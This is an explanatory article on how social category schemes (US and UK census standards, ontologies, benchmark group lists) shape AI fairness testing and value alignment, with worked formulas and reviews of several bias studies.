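# Social categories in AI fairness and value alignment: why the schemes should be made explicit and how bad ones do harm

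## What is a scheme of social categories, and who draws it up?

A category scheme is any set of groups that someone uses to sort people, such as the races on a census form, the religions in a drop-down menu or the countries in a survey. Anyone testing whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system treats people fairly, or whose values its answers resemble, needs a scheme first. People disagree about which groups exist, who belongs to them and how finely to divide them, so any scheme can be disputed, and a different scheme can give a different result.

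*Group fairness* is the requirement that some measure of a system's performance or decisions be equal across groups, such as equal error rates for women and men. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) retells the well-known case of a tool that predicted which American patients needed extra care. The tool used a patient's expected costs as a stand-in for sickness, and Black patients tend to cost less because they face more barriers to care. Only 17.7% of the patients it picked were Black; without the bias, the share would have been 46.5%. Calculating either figure required records that sorted patients by race. Carey and Wu add that such statistical measures protect the "average" member of a group but do not necessarily protect subgroups within it, so the protection they provide depends a good deal on how the group is defined.

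*Value alignment* means making an AI system's behaviour fit human values. Since people's values differ, someone has to choose whose values to use, and they often choose those of a group, such as Brazilians, Muslims or old people. A developer who wants a model to serve "Muslims" has already decided, probably without noticing, whether to count Sunni and Shia Muslims as one group or two.

### Parts and shapes

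The US government's standard for data on race and ethnicity is a convenient example because its makers documented so much of it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) sets out the current version, which binds all federal agencies.

An *axis* is one dimension of difference, here race and ethnicity together. The standard divides this axis into seven *groups*: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African, which was added in 2024. *Granularity* is how finely the axis is divided. "Korean" is finer than "Asian", and agencies must collect the finer groups too by default. A *membership rule* determines who belongs to a group. The preferred rule is to use the person's own answer. Where that is impossible, an agency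 may ask someone who knows the person, copy an existing record or have an observer judge by eye. The *relations* between groups are how they fit together. Every finer group must be counted within one of the seven, and one person may belong to several.

Schemes come in roughly three shapes. A flat list puts its groups side by side, like the seven names alone. A hierarchy is a tree where "Korean" sits under "Asian" and nowhere else, so totals add up. In an overlapping graph, a group can have several parents or span more than one axis.

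A scheme that includes Sikhs in England and Wales needs to be a graph, because "Sikh" fits under more than one heading. *Ethnic group, England and Wales* (Office for National Statistics, 2022) reports that in the 2021 census 77,000 people wrote in "Sikh" under "Other ethnic group", another 23,000 wrote it in under "Asian", and 524,000 gave Sikh as their religion. Some people are in both the ethnic and the religious counts. A researcher who wants to know how well a system works "for Sikhs" therefore has several populations to choose from, and the religious one is more than five times the size of the two ethnic ones combined.

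### Four people, two schemes

Leila, Mateo, Harpreet and Miriam are imaginary people. Leila's parents came from Iran. Mateo is a Black man from the Dominican Republic. Harpreet is a Sikh whose grandparents came from India. Miriam is an atheist of Jewish descent with Polish grandparents. Under the US standard, each of them can tick as many of the seven groups as apply. The census form for England and Wales divides five broad groups into 19 boxes, and each person ticks one.

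| Person | US standard, 2024 | England and Wales census, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Leila | Middle Eastern or North African | No Iranian box; probably a write-in under "Other ethnic group" |
| Mateo | Hispanic or Latino, and also Black or African American | One box only: Black, Mixed, or "Latin American" as a write-in under "Other" |
| Harpreet | Asian | Asian, by ticking "Indian", or "Other", by writing in "Sikh" there |
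| Miriam | White | White, or a write-in |

Leila's category changes between the two countries. One has a named group for her, while the other puts her in the category for everyone left over. The 1997 US rules would have classified her as White. Whether Harpreet's category changes depends on which of two true answers comes to mind first.

Mateo fits two categories in the American scheme but has to leave something out in the British one. Even in the American scheme, how he is recorded may depend on how the question is asked. The Office of Management and Budget describes interviews with Afro-Latino people who had ticked both "Hispanic or Latino" and "Black or African American" when they signed up. Shown the new combined question, about half ticked only "Hispanic or Latino". The interviews were few, and a much larger test found no significant difference between the question formats in the size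 of the Afro-Latino population. Still, some people answered the two forms differently, even though both relied on self-identification.

Miriam has no way to record that she is Jewish. Neither scheme lists Jewish as an ethnicity, and a list of religions does not help because she would truthfully answer "none". Westminster Brief's *Public Body Data Collection* reproduces a parliamentary debate in which a British MP passed on a request from a constituent, Jewish but not religious, who wanted to register as a member of an ethnic group. In reply to a question on the subject, the British housing ministry said that it follows the national standard and so classifies Sikhs and Jews as religious groups. Its answer appears in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2026).

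### Two meanings of "ontology"

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists and what basic kinds of thing there are. Whether races exist, and what they are if they do, is an ontological question. Computer scientists borrowed the word for an artefact, which Keet (2021) describes in *Bias in ontologies* as a logical theory of some subject. It specifies the subject's classes, the relations between them and the constraints that hold, in a form from which software can draw conclusions. Hospitals use ontologies to keep records consistent, and companies use them to merge databases. An *explicit ontology* of social groups is a category scheme written down with definitions, membership rules and relations, in formal logic or plain English.

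Keet's argument is that an ontology carries its makers' assumptions, and one of the examples shows the mechanism well. Genet, an ontology of moral theories that Keet helped to build, recognises four kinds of thing with moral value: humans, other animals, nature, and other sentient beings. The list is closed. Suppose a user adds robots as a further kind, and states that robots are not humans, animals or nature. The reasoning software then concludes

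$$\text{Robot} \sqsubseteq \text{OtherSentient},$$

which means that every robot is a sentient being, whether or not the user believes it. If the user rules that out as well, the software concludes that the class of robots cannot have any members. The remaining option is to rewrite the original axioms and lose compatibility with Genet. A closed list of ethnic groups with no write-in line would do much the same to Miriam, who would end up in a group she does not recognise or in none.

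Keet sorts such assumptions into eight types: philosophical, purpose, science, granularity, linguistic, socio-cultural, political or religious, and economic. People make some of them explicitly and others without noticing. A company that insures employees' spouses must decide whether its ontology allows one spouse or several, and whether to record the spouse's gender, and any answer assumes a view of marriage. Keet also examined three ontologies that different teams built for COVID-19 data in 2020. One had only two genders, female and male, and the spouse was the only family member who could be infected. Another listed ten countries, among them Hong Kong and Taiwan, whose status is disputed, and West Africa, which is a region. Its only entry for biological sex was "male", so nobody could use it to label the growing literature on women and the disease.

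"Bias" is a stretched word here, because it covers both a declared preference for one philosophical framework and the accidental omission of women, which are different sorts of fault. The eight types are also one author's preliminary sorting, tried on three ontologies. But the central claim does not need a large sample, because anyone can check the marriage example by trying to write a neutral version. Keet suggests making the shared ontology as permissive as possible and leaving restrictions to each database. Keet could notice that women were missing because the list was available to read.

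### Where the ready-made lists come from

Few AI researchers draw up their own groups. They tend to take the axes from anti-discrimination law. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic on which law or policy forbids discrimination, and Carey and Wu list race, ethnicity, gender, religion, age, disability and sexual orientation as the usual ones. But a statute can forbid discrimination by religion without naming any religions, so the groups within each axis have to come from somewhere else.

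Researchers usually take their list of nations from an official source, and these sources differ. The United Nations has 193 member states, while the international standard for country codes, ISO 3166, has 249 entries, including Taiwan, Hong Kong and some uninhabited islands. For religions, researchers can use surveys such as those of the Pew Research Center, whose global counts group Sikhs, Jains and Baha'is under "other religions". For race and ethnicity, they mostly use a census.

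The United States and Britain both let people choose their own categories from a limited list, but the lists differ considerably, even though the two countries share a language. Latin Americans are one of the seven main groups in the United States. In England and Wales they have no box, and 76,000 people wrote themselves in under "Other". Polish people have a box in the detailed American list, while the 614,000 in England and Wales had to write their answer in. The British form has boxes for Roma and for Irish Travellers, which the American standard lacks. Someone with one Black and one white parent ticks two groups in America, whereas Britain has a separate "Mixed or Multiple" group.

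Both lists have changed over time. The American standard of 1977 had four races and a separate question on Hispanic origin. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) says that people of mixed descent were to be placed in the category that best matched their "recognition in [their] community", so the choice depended on how other people saw them. The 1997 revision made self-identification the preferred method. *Understanding the New OMB Race and Ethnicity Standards* (2025), from AAPOR, an association of opinion researchers, says that Americans could choose several races on the census from 2000. The 2024 version merged the two questions, partly because asking them separately worked poorly. In 2020, 43.5% of the people who identified as Hispanic or Latino either gave no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race".

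In the figures, changes of this kind look like changes in the population itself. Between 2010 and 2020 the share of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 2.9% to 10.2%. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) notes that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the rise to improvements in its question design, coding and processing.

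Groups can be real even though people draw up the categories. A group is *socially constructed* if it exists because people draw a distinction and keep acting on it. Money and national borders exist in the same way, and a traveller without the right passport can still be turned back. The Office of Management and Budget calls its own categories "socio-political constructs" and says they are not defined by biology or genetics, though its wording about descent from "original peoples" makes this easy to forget. Treating a category that people made as if it were a fact of nature is called *reification*. How far race and sex are constructed is disputed, but an AI system can certainly have higher error rates for a constructed group than for others.

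### Who holds the pen

In both countries, officials draft the categories, consulting widely but leaving out most of what people request. The American working group drew its members from 35 federal bodies, and the public sent over 20,000 comments. Many commenters wanted Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people included in the new Middle Eastern or North African group. The officials weighed these requests against a 2015 test in which 12.6% of Armenian respondents, 8.0% of Sudanese respondents and no Somali respondents chose that box when it was on the form. They left all three out of the group's list of examples. For the more detailed boxes, they chose the largest populations within each main group, reasoning that small samples give imprecise figures and threaten privacy. The reason is statistically sound, but the choice keeps small groups invisible in the data.

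British statisticians are now revising their list of ethnic groups. The Government Statistical Service's *April 2026 update* (2026) reports 1,433 responses to a consultation, 1,320 of them from individuals, and gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for a tested standard. People asked for more than 180 additional groups. According to the feedback on the ONS's *Government Statistical Service Harmonisation* (2025) page, the final question cannot include them all, partly because answers must be comparable over time and space on a paper form is limited. In *RSS responds to ONS consultations on ethnicity standards and Census 2031*, the Royal Statistical Society says that adding boxes is not enough and calls for a review from first principles.

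Politicians can also try to change the scheme. The 2021 census form offered "Black Welsh" and "Asian Welsh", but only in Wales. In *Lib Dem MP brings 'St George's bill' to add Black English*, the journalist Self (2026) reported that the president of the Liberal Democrats brought a bill in November 2026 to add "Black English" and "Asian English".

The American dispute is over whether the census should ask about race and ethnicity at all. In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed dropping both from the 2030 census, arguing that the count "should be colorblind" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some form of the question has appeared on the census since 1790. By the start of November the plan was still a proposal and had drawn more than 100,000 public comments. Of the 52,424 published by mid-October, 86% opposed it, although people who comment on federal proposals are not representative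 of the country. Congress has final authority over the count, as NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) notes.

Dropping the question would not abolish the categories. Contreras reports that the bureau could still take people's race from government records and ask about it in other surveys, and that it has not explained how it would produce detailed racial counts without asking everyone. Civil rights advocates object that officials would gain power over a classification that respondents now make for themselves. The seven groups could stay the same while existing records, rather than people's own answers, determined who belongs to each.

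## Where do AI systems depend on such a scheme without saying so?

The people who build and test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, sort people into groups at nearly every stage of their work. Unlike the categories on a census form, which everyone who fills it in can see, theirs are mostly in code, in appendices or in instructions that users never see. One way to find them is to follow a single system from its training data to its release. Suppose a company is building a chatbot that helps people write job applications, and wants it to treat its users fairly.

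### Filtering and labelling text

The company first collects text from the web and removes what it does not want the model to learn. The crudest filter drops every page that contains a word on a blocklist. Whoever writes the list decides which words about people are suspicious, and a careless choice can remove a group's own harmless writing along with the abuse. A list of allowed words requires a similar decision, because the filter keeps pages about a group only if someone thought to include its name.

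A more careful company would use a classifier, a program that labels each text. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, tested how well language models do this. They took 46,781 texts from twelve English datasets and labelled each by which of nine axes it uses to attack or stereotype people. The nine axes are gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. Many countries legally protect the first seven, but only a few places, such as France and Berlin, protect the last two. The scheme labels a text "unbiased" if it targets none of the nine.

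That rule causes a problem for a stereotype that *McBE* (Lan, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example of prejudice in China: that people from Henan province are petty thieves. Regional origin is not one of the nine axes, and the fine-tuned classifiers have only one output per axis, so even a well-trained classifier cannot label a text as prejudiced against people from Henan. At best it will misclassify the text under nationality or ethnicity.

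Majumdar and colleagues also had to reconcile twelve sets of labels that other people had drawn up. One dataset classed hostility to Arabs under race and another under religion. They chose race, and reserved religion for texts that explicitly target a religious group such as Muslims. They put hostility to Mexicans under nationality, and hostility to Jews under both race and religion. Miriam, whose Jewish descent had no box in either census, therefore falls under two axes here. They dropped texts whose original label, such as "victim", fitted nowhere. Readers can dispute these choices only because the team published them.

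Their labels record the axis, such as religion or age, but not the group within it. The team gave the rarer axes extra weight in training and checked whether detection works equally well across axes, but did neither for the groups within an axis. A classifier that caught most abuse of Muslims and missed most abuse of Sikhs could therefore still do well on religion if the test texts mention few Sikhs.

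### Choosing the annotators

Choosing who labels a classifier's training data is another decision about groups. Lan and colleagues recruited 30 native Chinese graduate students to annotate McBE, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for bias in Chinese. Five students classified each sentence, with the majority usually deciding, and six scored the severity of its bias from 0 to 10.

One of their sample sentences says that a man's undergraduate university was average, so he did not work very hard as a graduate student either. It belongs to the subcategory "education level" and has an average severity of 5. Everyone who scored it had got into graduate school. We cannot tell whether people who left school at sixteen would have scored it differently, because the team asked none of them. The team handled disagreement carefully, but only among graduate students. When scores differed by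 more than 3.5 points, the annotators discussed the sentence and scored it again, and experts decided the remaining cases.

### Dividing up the test data

The company then has to test its working model. One method is to divide the test data by group and compare the error rates. This only works for groups recorded in the data.

Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments from 142 publications, which used 36 tabular datasets in total. None of the datasets records religion or belief, although all eight human-rights and anti-discrimination sources they compared forbid discrimination on that ground. Three datasets include information on disability or health, but none of the experiments used it.

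Privacy law is part of the explanation. The European Union's data protection rules restrict the use of data on religion and health, which makes it harder to check whether a system breaks anti-discrimination law. Simson and colleagues doubt that privacy law explains everything, since socioeconomic data are more often available and researchers still tend to ignore them. Researchers also delete small groups or merge them into "other", often just to reduce many groups to two. For 47 of the 280 experiments, the published material gave too little information for even an educated guess about which attributes the researchers had treated as protected.

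### Swapping one group for another

A chatbot's users do not arrive with a table of attributes, so testers often write the groups into the questions. A *counterfactual test* changes only the group mentioned or implied in an input and checks whether the output changes. In one of McBE's five tasks, the testers take a sentence with a gap and fill the gap with each word on a list in turn, which gives them $n$ sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$. For each one they compute the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is higher the less probable the sentence is according to the model. Then they take the variance,

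$$V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathrm{NLL}(s_i)-\overline{\mathrm{NLL}}\right)^2,$$

and turn it into a score of $100\,e^{-rV}$, where $r$ is about 1.8. A model for which all the sentences are equally probable scores 100. With a variance of 1 the score is already down to about 16.

The formula makes it easy to see why a test can find nothing about a group missing from its list. The sum runs over the words on the list. A group that is not there contributes no term, so no amount of prejudice against it can lower the score, and asking more questions of the same kind will not help. (The score has a separate weakness, which is that a sentence can be improbable simply because it contains a rare word.)

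Testers can also imply a group through a name, and then they need a rule for deciding which names belong to which group. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to describe imaginary people. Some prompts stated the person's race and others gave only a first name. To choose the names, the team used an analysis of babies born in New York City between 2011 and 2016, which gave each name an "ethnic neutrality index":

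$$1-\left(P_{\text{White}}^2+P_{\text{Hispanic}}^2+P_{\text{Black}}^2+P_{\text{Asian}}^2\right).$$

Each $P$ is the share of babies with that name who belong to the group. A name found in only one group scores 0, and a name spread evenly over all four groups scores 0.75. The team took the names with the lowest scores.

When OpenAI's GPT-4o mini received the "White" names, it made 80% of the people Jewish and 4% Christian. Two other models made 24% and 16% of them rabbis. This is probably because the most exclusively White names in New York are those of its Orthodox Jewish families, so the list labelled "White" mostly represented a small and unusual part of the White population. The team chose the rule to keep their subjective judgement out of the labelling, and it did. But it selected each group's most distinctive names, which are not its typical names, and a reader could not tell this from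 the label "White".

### Picking from a fixed list

Other tests make the model choose between groups. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi et al., 2025) introduces the Silenced Bias Benchmark to study prejudices that a model's refusals normally conceal. Each question names a role, such as "a promotable employee" or "a healthcare scammer", and the model must pick the most likely of ten groups. The benchmark combines 30 roles, 16 categories and 10 wordings into 4,800 questions. For each role and category, it measures the difference in how often the model picks its most-chosen and least-chosen groups.

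The scheme treats the ten groups in each category as mutually exclusive, and an answer is valid only if it contains exactly one of them. The options for one question are American, Iranian, Russian, Iraqi, British, Indian, Ukrainian, Chinese, Israeli and French, although the team says it took nationalities from the far longer list of United Nations member states. The answers "Nigerian" and "American and Iranian" are both invalid, even though Leila may be both American and Iranian.

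Himelstein and colleagues defend the fixed lists on statistical grounds, with some justification. Ten groups per category give stable measurements that can be compared across categories, whereas covering every combination of identities would leave very few answers for each. They concede that the lists may miss "intersectional or emerging identities (e.g., mixed-race)", but "emerging" seems the wrong word for mixed-race identity, since a tenth of Americans described themselves that way in 2020.

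### Five schemes side by side

Two further studies help show how much the lists vary. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) used 50 descriptions of people, from "White" to "union leader", to test whether it matters where such a label appears in a model's instructions. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) is about whether developers can remove a model's biases without removing its ability to recognise demographic groups.

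| Work | Axes | Groups | Stated source of the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himelstein and colleagues (Silenced Bias Benchmark) | 16, of which 12 concern social groups | 10 per axis | UN member states, US Census Bureau, Pew Research Center and others, mostly by way of HolisticBias |
| Lan and colleagues (McBE) | 12 | 82 subcategories | Chinese labour and disability law; news, forums and social media |
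| Majumdar and colleagues | 9 | None below the axis | Anti-discrimination law in the US, UK and EU, with French and Berlin law for two axes |
| Neumann and colleagues | 6 | 50 | EU data protection law, HolisticBias and research on stigmatised groups in the US |
| *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* | Race and gender, besides education and profession | 4 races, 2 genders | For race and gender, "categories used in prior LLM bias studies" |

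The four axes of the Silenced Bias Benchmark that do not concern social groups are invented words, placeholders such as "Person A", technology celebrities and politicians. HolisticBias, which appears twice in the table, is a dataset of terms for describing people that researchers at Meta published in 2022. Two of the five schemes draw on it, so their agreement on an axis is weak evidence that the axis is the right one. An omission from HolisticBias can also pass into the newer schemes without anybody reconsidering it.

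The sources explain some otherwise puzzling axes. Neumann and colleagues include trade union membership among their six because European law gives special protection to data about it, and McBE includes "region" and "subculture" because its makers looked at Chinese society. The list of eight religions and beliefs that Neumann and colleagues used includes Paganism but not Sikhism, so their study doesn't measure how models treat Harpreet's religion.

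Researchers disagree even about which axes an existing dataset covers. Lan and colleagues describe StereoSet, a widely used collection of stereotypes, as covering gender, occupation, race and religion. Majumdar and colleagues list gender, race, nationality and religion. Of the twelve datasets they combined, all cover gender, eight cover race and only four cover age. A company that picked three or four popular benchmarks would probably test gender several times and might never test age, which would be a serious gap for a tool that helps people apply for jobs.

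### Fitting the answers to the list

Language models often give unexpected answers, so researchers write coding rules to fit them into their categories. Wang and colleagues told the models to choose each person's religion from six options: Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and unaffiliated. One answer was "Unaffiliated [Buddhist/Taoist leanings]", which the team recorded as "unaffiliated". The coding rule discarded both leanings, even though Buddhist was one of the six options.

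Under the same set of rules, "Catholic" became "Christian", "upper-middle-class" became "upper-class" and "Neutral (Leans Liberal)" became "neutral". The rules have no obvious common principle. When an answer falls between two categories, the rule for social class assigns it to the more extreme one, the rule for politics to the middle, and the rule for religion to no religion. The rule for religion also pushes results toward one of the study's findings, that models make too many people Christian or unaffiliated. It probably affected few answers, since the prompt asked for a single item from the list, and the finding would likely hold under a different rule. But a reader who saw only the percentages would not know there had been a choice.

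A coding rule can also fail by being too literal. In *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026), models linked demographic groups to judgements that a biased text is or is not acceptable, and the researchers counted how often the linked group was the one the text targets. For texts about immigrants, the rule accepted only answers containing "immigrant" or "immigrants". The models often named a particular immigrant group instead, which the rule counted as a miss. The researchers noticed this, read the answers by hand and judged that the figure for immigrants would have differed from those for other groups anyway.

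### Comparing a model with a survey

The company may also want to know whose opinions its chatbot's answers resemble. The usual approach is to ask the model survey questions and compare its answers with those of people whom the survey organisation has already sorted into groups, most often by country. The comparison can only cover groups that the organisation recorded. Wang and colleagues compared their imaginary people with American survey data on real ones and found, for example, that the models made far too many of the imaginary people liberal. When given only a name, GPT-4o mini also made every member of Generation Alpha, the children born from 2013 to 2023, a liberal. Wang and colleagues had no survey data on the politics of this age group, so they could not tell whether this was a distortion.

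### Release, and the instructions that users cannot see

Before release, the company has to decide whether the model is safe enough. The largest developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would require them to add safeguards or stop. According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a large gap in performance between racial groups would not oblige the developer to act. Silva names two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Even under these two frameworks, someone would have to choose which groups to compare before anyone could tell whether a model discriminates.

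Categories can enter again after release through the *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message and that takes priority over it. The model's developer writes one, and a company that builds on the model can add its own, for instance to tell the model that the user is a Christian or a child. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models the same demographic label either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six wrote more biased descriptions of people, as measured by the sentiment of the text, when the label was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models.

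Users normally cannot see this text. Microsoft's Azure service suggests a system prompt to its customers that tells the model to decline politely if anyone asks about its rules. If the company's software had guessed from Mateo's surname that he was Hispanic and left out that he is Black, he would have no way to find out, or to correct it by ticking another box as he could on a census form.

### How researchers have justified their racial categories

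These lists would matter less if researchers routinely explained them. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) checked whether researchers did so in papers published from 2018 to 2020 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in AI. They selected papers whose abstracts contained terms such as "fair", "bias" or "parity" and whose text mentioned race or racism. After they removed false matches and five short abstracts, 60 papers remained. Abdu read these line by line and coded how each one defined race, how it handled multiracial people, and any reason it gave for its choice, using codes drawn partly from earlier scholarship and partly from the papers themselves.

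Of the 60 papers, 24 mentioned race but did not use racial categories. Another 12 left it to whoever applied the method to specify the groups. The remaining 24 named specific groups, using 14 different schemes between them. Eleven papers compared Black and white people or close equivalents, three compared white with non-white people, and two compared Black with non-Black people. Two used skin tone as a stand-in for race. Eight papers included more than two races, with nine different lists among them. None of the papers used the exact scheme of the US census.

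Four papers switched between schemes. In one, the first analysis had Asian and Hispanic categories and the second did not, and the authors did not say whether they had moved those people into "Other" or dropped them. Only 3 of the 24 papers disclosed how they classified multiracial people. One had a "mixed" group, one put them under "other" and one left them out. In the papers that compared Black and white people, someone with one Black and one white parent could have counted as either, both or neither.

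The papers also used "race" in different senses. Of the 60 papers, 27 treated it as a legally protected attribute. Others treated it as social status or membership in a minority, or just called it "sensitive", a term borrowed from privacy research that few of them explained. Only about 7% treated race as personal identity, although a person's own answer is the preferred source under the American standard.

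Thirteen of the 60 papers gave some reason for their scheme, including nine of the 24 with specific groups. Some reasons were practical, for example that the Los Angeles City Attorney's office had recorded the data that way, or that an algorithm could handle only two groups. One paper had no data on any sensitive attribute, so it used the first yes-or-no variable in the dataset as a substitute. Others appealed to precedent. A well-known 2018 study of face analysis explained why it used a scale of skin types from dermatology, and a 2020 paper then used skin colour because it was "similar to prior work".

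Abdu and colleagues worry that researchers with so much freedom, who explain so little, could pick the scheme under which the groups look equal, though they do not show that anyone did. They also accept that different settings can call for different racial categories. This seems right, and it makes the lack of stated reasons a bigger problem than the variety of schemes. The evidence is limited because one person did the coding, the papers come from the first three years of one conference, and some authors may have put their reasons in supplements.

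These figures are old, and later counts have measured different things. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, likewise criticizes researchers for paying little attention to justifying the racial categories they choose. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, which uses four races and two genders, shows that researchers were still appealing to precedent at the end of 2025. It does say that its categories are simplified, which most of the early papers did not.

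The newest and by far the largest count measures how often researchers mention race, not how they define it. Silva used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, 8 mentioned race. Over half of the 254 papers that focused on race appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers.

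This count also depends on a category scheme. The study assigned each paper exactly one main subject, and its definition of "AI ethics" included discrimination while its definition of "AI safety" did not. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore be classified under ethics almost automatically, which accounts for at least some of the near-absence of race from safety research. Silva acknowledges this and calls the definitions the study's main design decision. The sorting has less effect on another result, that only 3 of the 254 papers on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

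## How does the choice of categories change the result of a fairness test?

A test for group fairness compares numbers between groups, so changing the groups can change the result even if the system stays the same. Suppose a system decides whom to flag, for example which patients need urgent care. Let $T=1$ if a person should be flagged and $T=0$ if not. Let $D=1$ if the system flags the person, let $S$ be the risk score behind that decision, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of groups.

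### Three formulas and a missing list

*Equal selection rates*, also known as demographic or statistical parity, means that the system flags the same share of every group:

$$P(D=1\mid g)=P(D=1\mid h)\quad\text{for all } g,h\in\mathcal{G}.$$

*Equal error rates* means that the system makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group. For people it should have flagged but missed, this is

$$P(D=0\mid T=1,\,g)=P(D=0\mid T=1,\,h)\quad\text{for all } g,h\in\mathcal{G},$$

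and the formula for false alarms is the same with $D=1$ and $T=0$.

*Calibration within groups* means that a score can be taken at face value whatever the person's group. Of the people in a group with a score of 0.3, 30% should turn out to need flagging:

$$P(T=1\mid S=s,\,g)=s\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and all } g\in\mathcal{G}.$$

*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) points out that a tester can compare selection rates using the decisions alone, but the other comparisons also require knowing what really happened to each person.

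Every formula ends by ranging over $\mathcal{G}$, and none of them says what is in it. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, write a large family of such tests in one line,

$$|m(g)-m(\text{everyone})|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } g\in\mathcal{G},$$

where $m$ is any measure of performance and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the tester will accept. The tester has to supply the groups too. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* treats that choice as a moral question. If a single employer turned away left-handed applicants, we might just call it irrational. Handedness would deserve special concern if it held people back across society, as race and gender have.

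The choice of groups also affects which fairness requirements a system can meet at the same time. *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* (2023) summarises a result by Kleinberg and colleagues that a system cannot have both calibration within groups and equal error rates across them unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. The base rate is the share of people in a group who should be flagged. Two broad groups can have equal base rates while the smaller groups inside them do not, so a system may be able to meet both requirements for the broad groups but not for the smaller ones.

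### The same 400 mistakes

Suppose a system screens 2,000 people who should be flagged, 1,000 in group X and 1,000 in group Y. It misses 200 in each group, or 20%, so it passes a test of equal miss rates.

Now suppose that Y consists of two smaller groups. Y1 has 800 people, of whom the system misses 15%, and Y2 has 200, of whom it misses 40%. The rate for Y is the average of the two, weighted by size:

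$$0.8\times 0.15+0.2\times 0.40=0.20.$$

The table shows the results when the tester sorts the same people in different ways. The last row assumes that half of each group (X, Y1 and Y2) is under 50 and that age does not affect the miss rates.

| Scheme | People missed | Miss rates | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 200 of 1,000; 200 of 1,000 | 20%, 20% | none |
| X, Y1 and Y2 | 200 of 1,000; 120 of 800; 80 of 200 | 20%, 15%, 40% | 25 points |
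| X with Y2, and Y1 | 280 of 1,200; 120 of 800 | 23%, 15% | 8 points |
| Under 50, and 50 or over | 200 of 1,000; 200 of 1,000 | 20%, 20% | none |

The system makes the same 400 mistakes in every row. A tester who allowed a gap of 10 points would pass the system under three schemes and fail it under one.

A group's rate is an average of the rates of its parts, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. Splitting groups can therefore widen the largest gap between groups' rates or leave it unchanged, but never narrow it. Simson and colleagues found that researchers often merge small groups into "other". If fairness is measured by the largest gap, merging can only make a system look fairer or leave its result unchanged.

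Testing each axis separately can miss unfairness to groups defined by a combination of axes. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, quotes an extreme example from Kearns and colleagues, in which a system selects all Black men, all white women and nobody else. If the four groups are equal in size, the system selects half of each race and half of each gender, so it passes both tests even though it never selects a Black woman or a white man. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering".

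### Emergency patients in Boston

These examples are invented, and real differences within groups might be too small to matter. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) looked for such differences in the records of 418,000 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department. Patients could describe themselves broadly, as "Asian", or narrowly, as "Asian - Chinese", which gave four coarse groups (White, Black, Hispanic/Latino and Asian) and 26 fine ones.

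They examined three outcomes: admission to hospital (about 45% of visits), death in hospital or admission to intensive care within 12 hours (about 6%), and a return visit within 72 hours (about 3%). They tested five risk scores. Two were established medical scores, NEWS and CART, which are simple sums based on vital signs and age. The other three were statistical models they trained, one for each outcome.

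They measured performance in four ways: the miss rate, the false-alarm rate, AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. AUPRC summarises how well a score identifies the true cases without flagging too many other patients.

In 34 of the 48 combinations of outcome, measure and coarse group for the trained models, at least one fine group differed significantly from its coarse group, even after a correction for the number of tests. For all three outcomes, the models had a lower AUPRC for Brazilian patients, whom the scheme counted as White, than for White patients as a whole. In predicting admission, the model did worse for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and better for Salvadorans.

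Movva and colleagues then calculated the standard deviation of each measure across the four coarse groups and compared it with the average standard deviation across the fine groups inside each coarse group. The variation inside the coarse groups was larger in 9 of 12 comparisons, sometimes more than twice as large. A study that compared only the four coarse groups would have missed all the variation inside them.

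Noise could produce a similar pattern, since figures for small groups vary more by chance. The team therefore repeated the comparison with the coarse groups cut down to the average size of the fine ones, and the variation inside the coarse groups was still larger. This check is probably weaker than it sounds, because a few very large fine groups pull the average well above the size of most fine groups. The significance tests are better evidence that the differences are real. The data also come from only one hospital, and the pattern may differ elsewhere.

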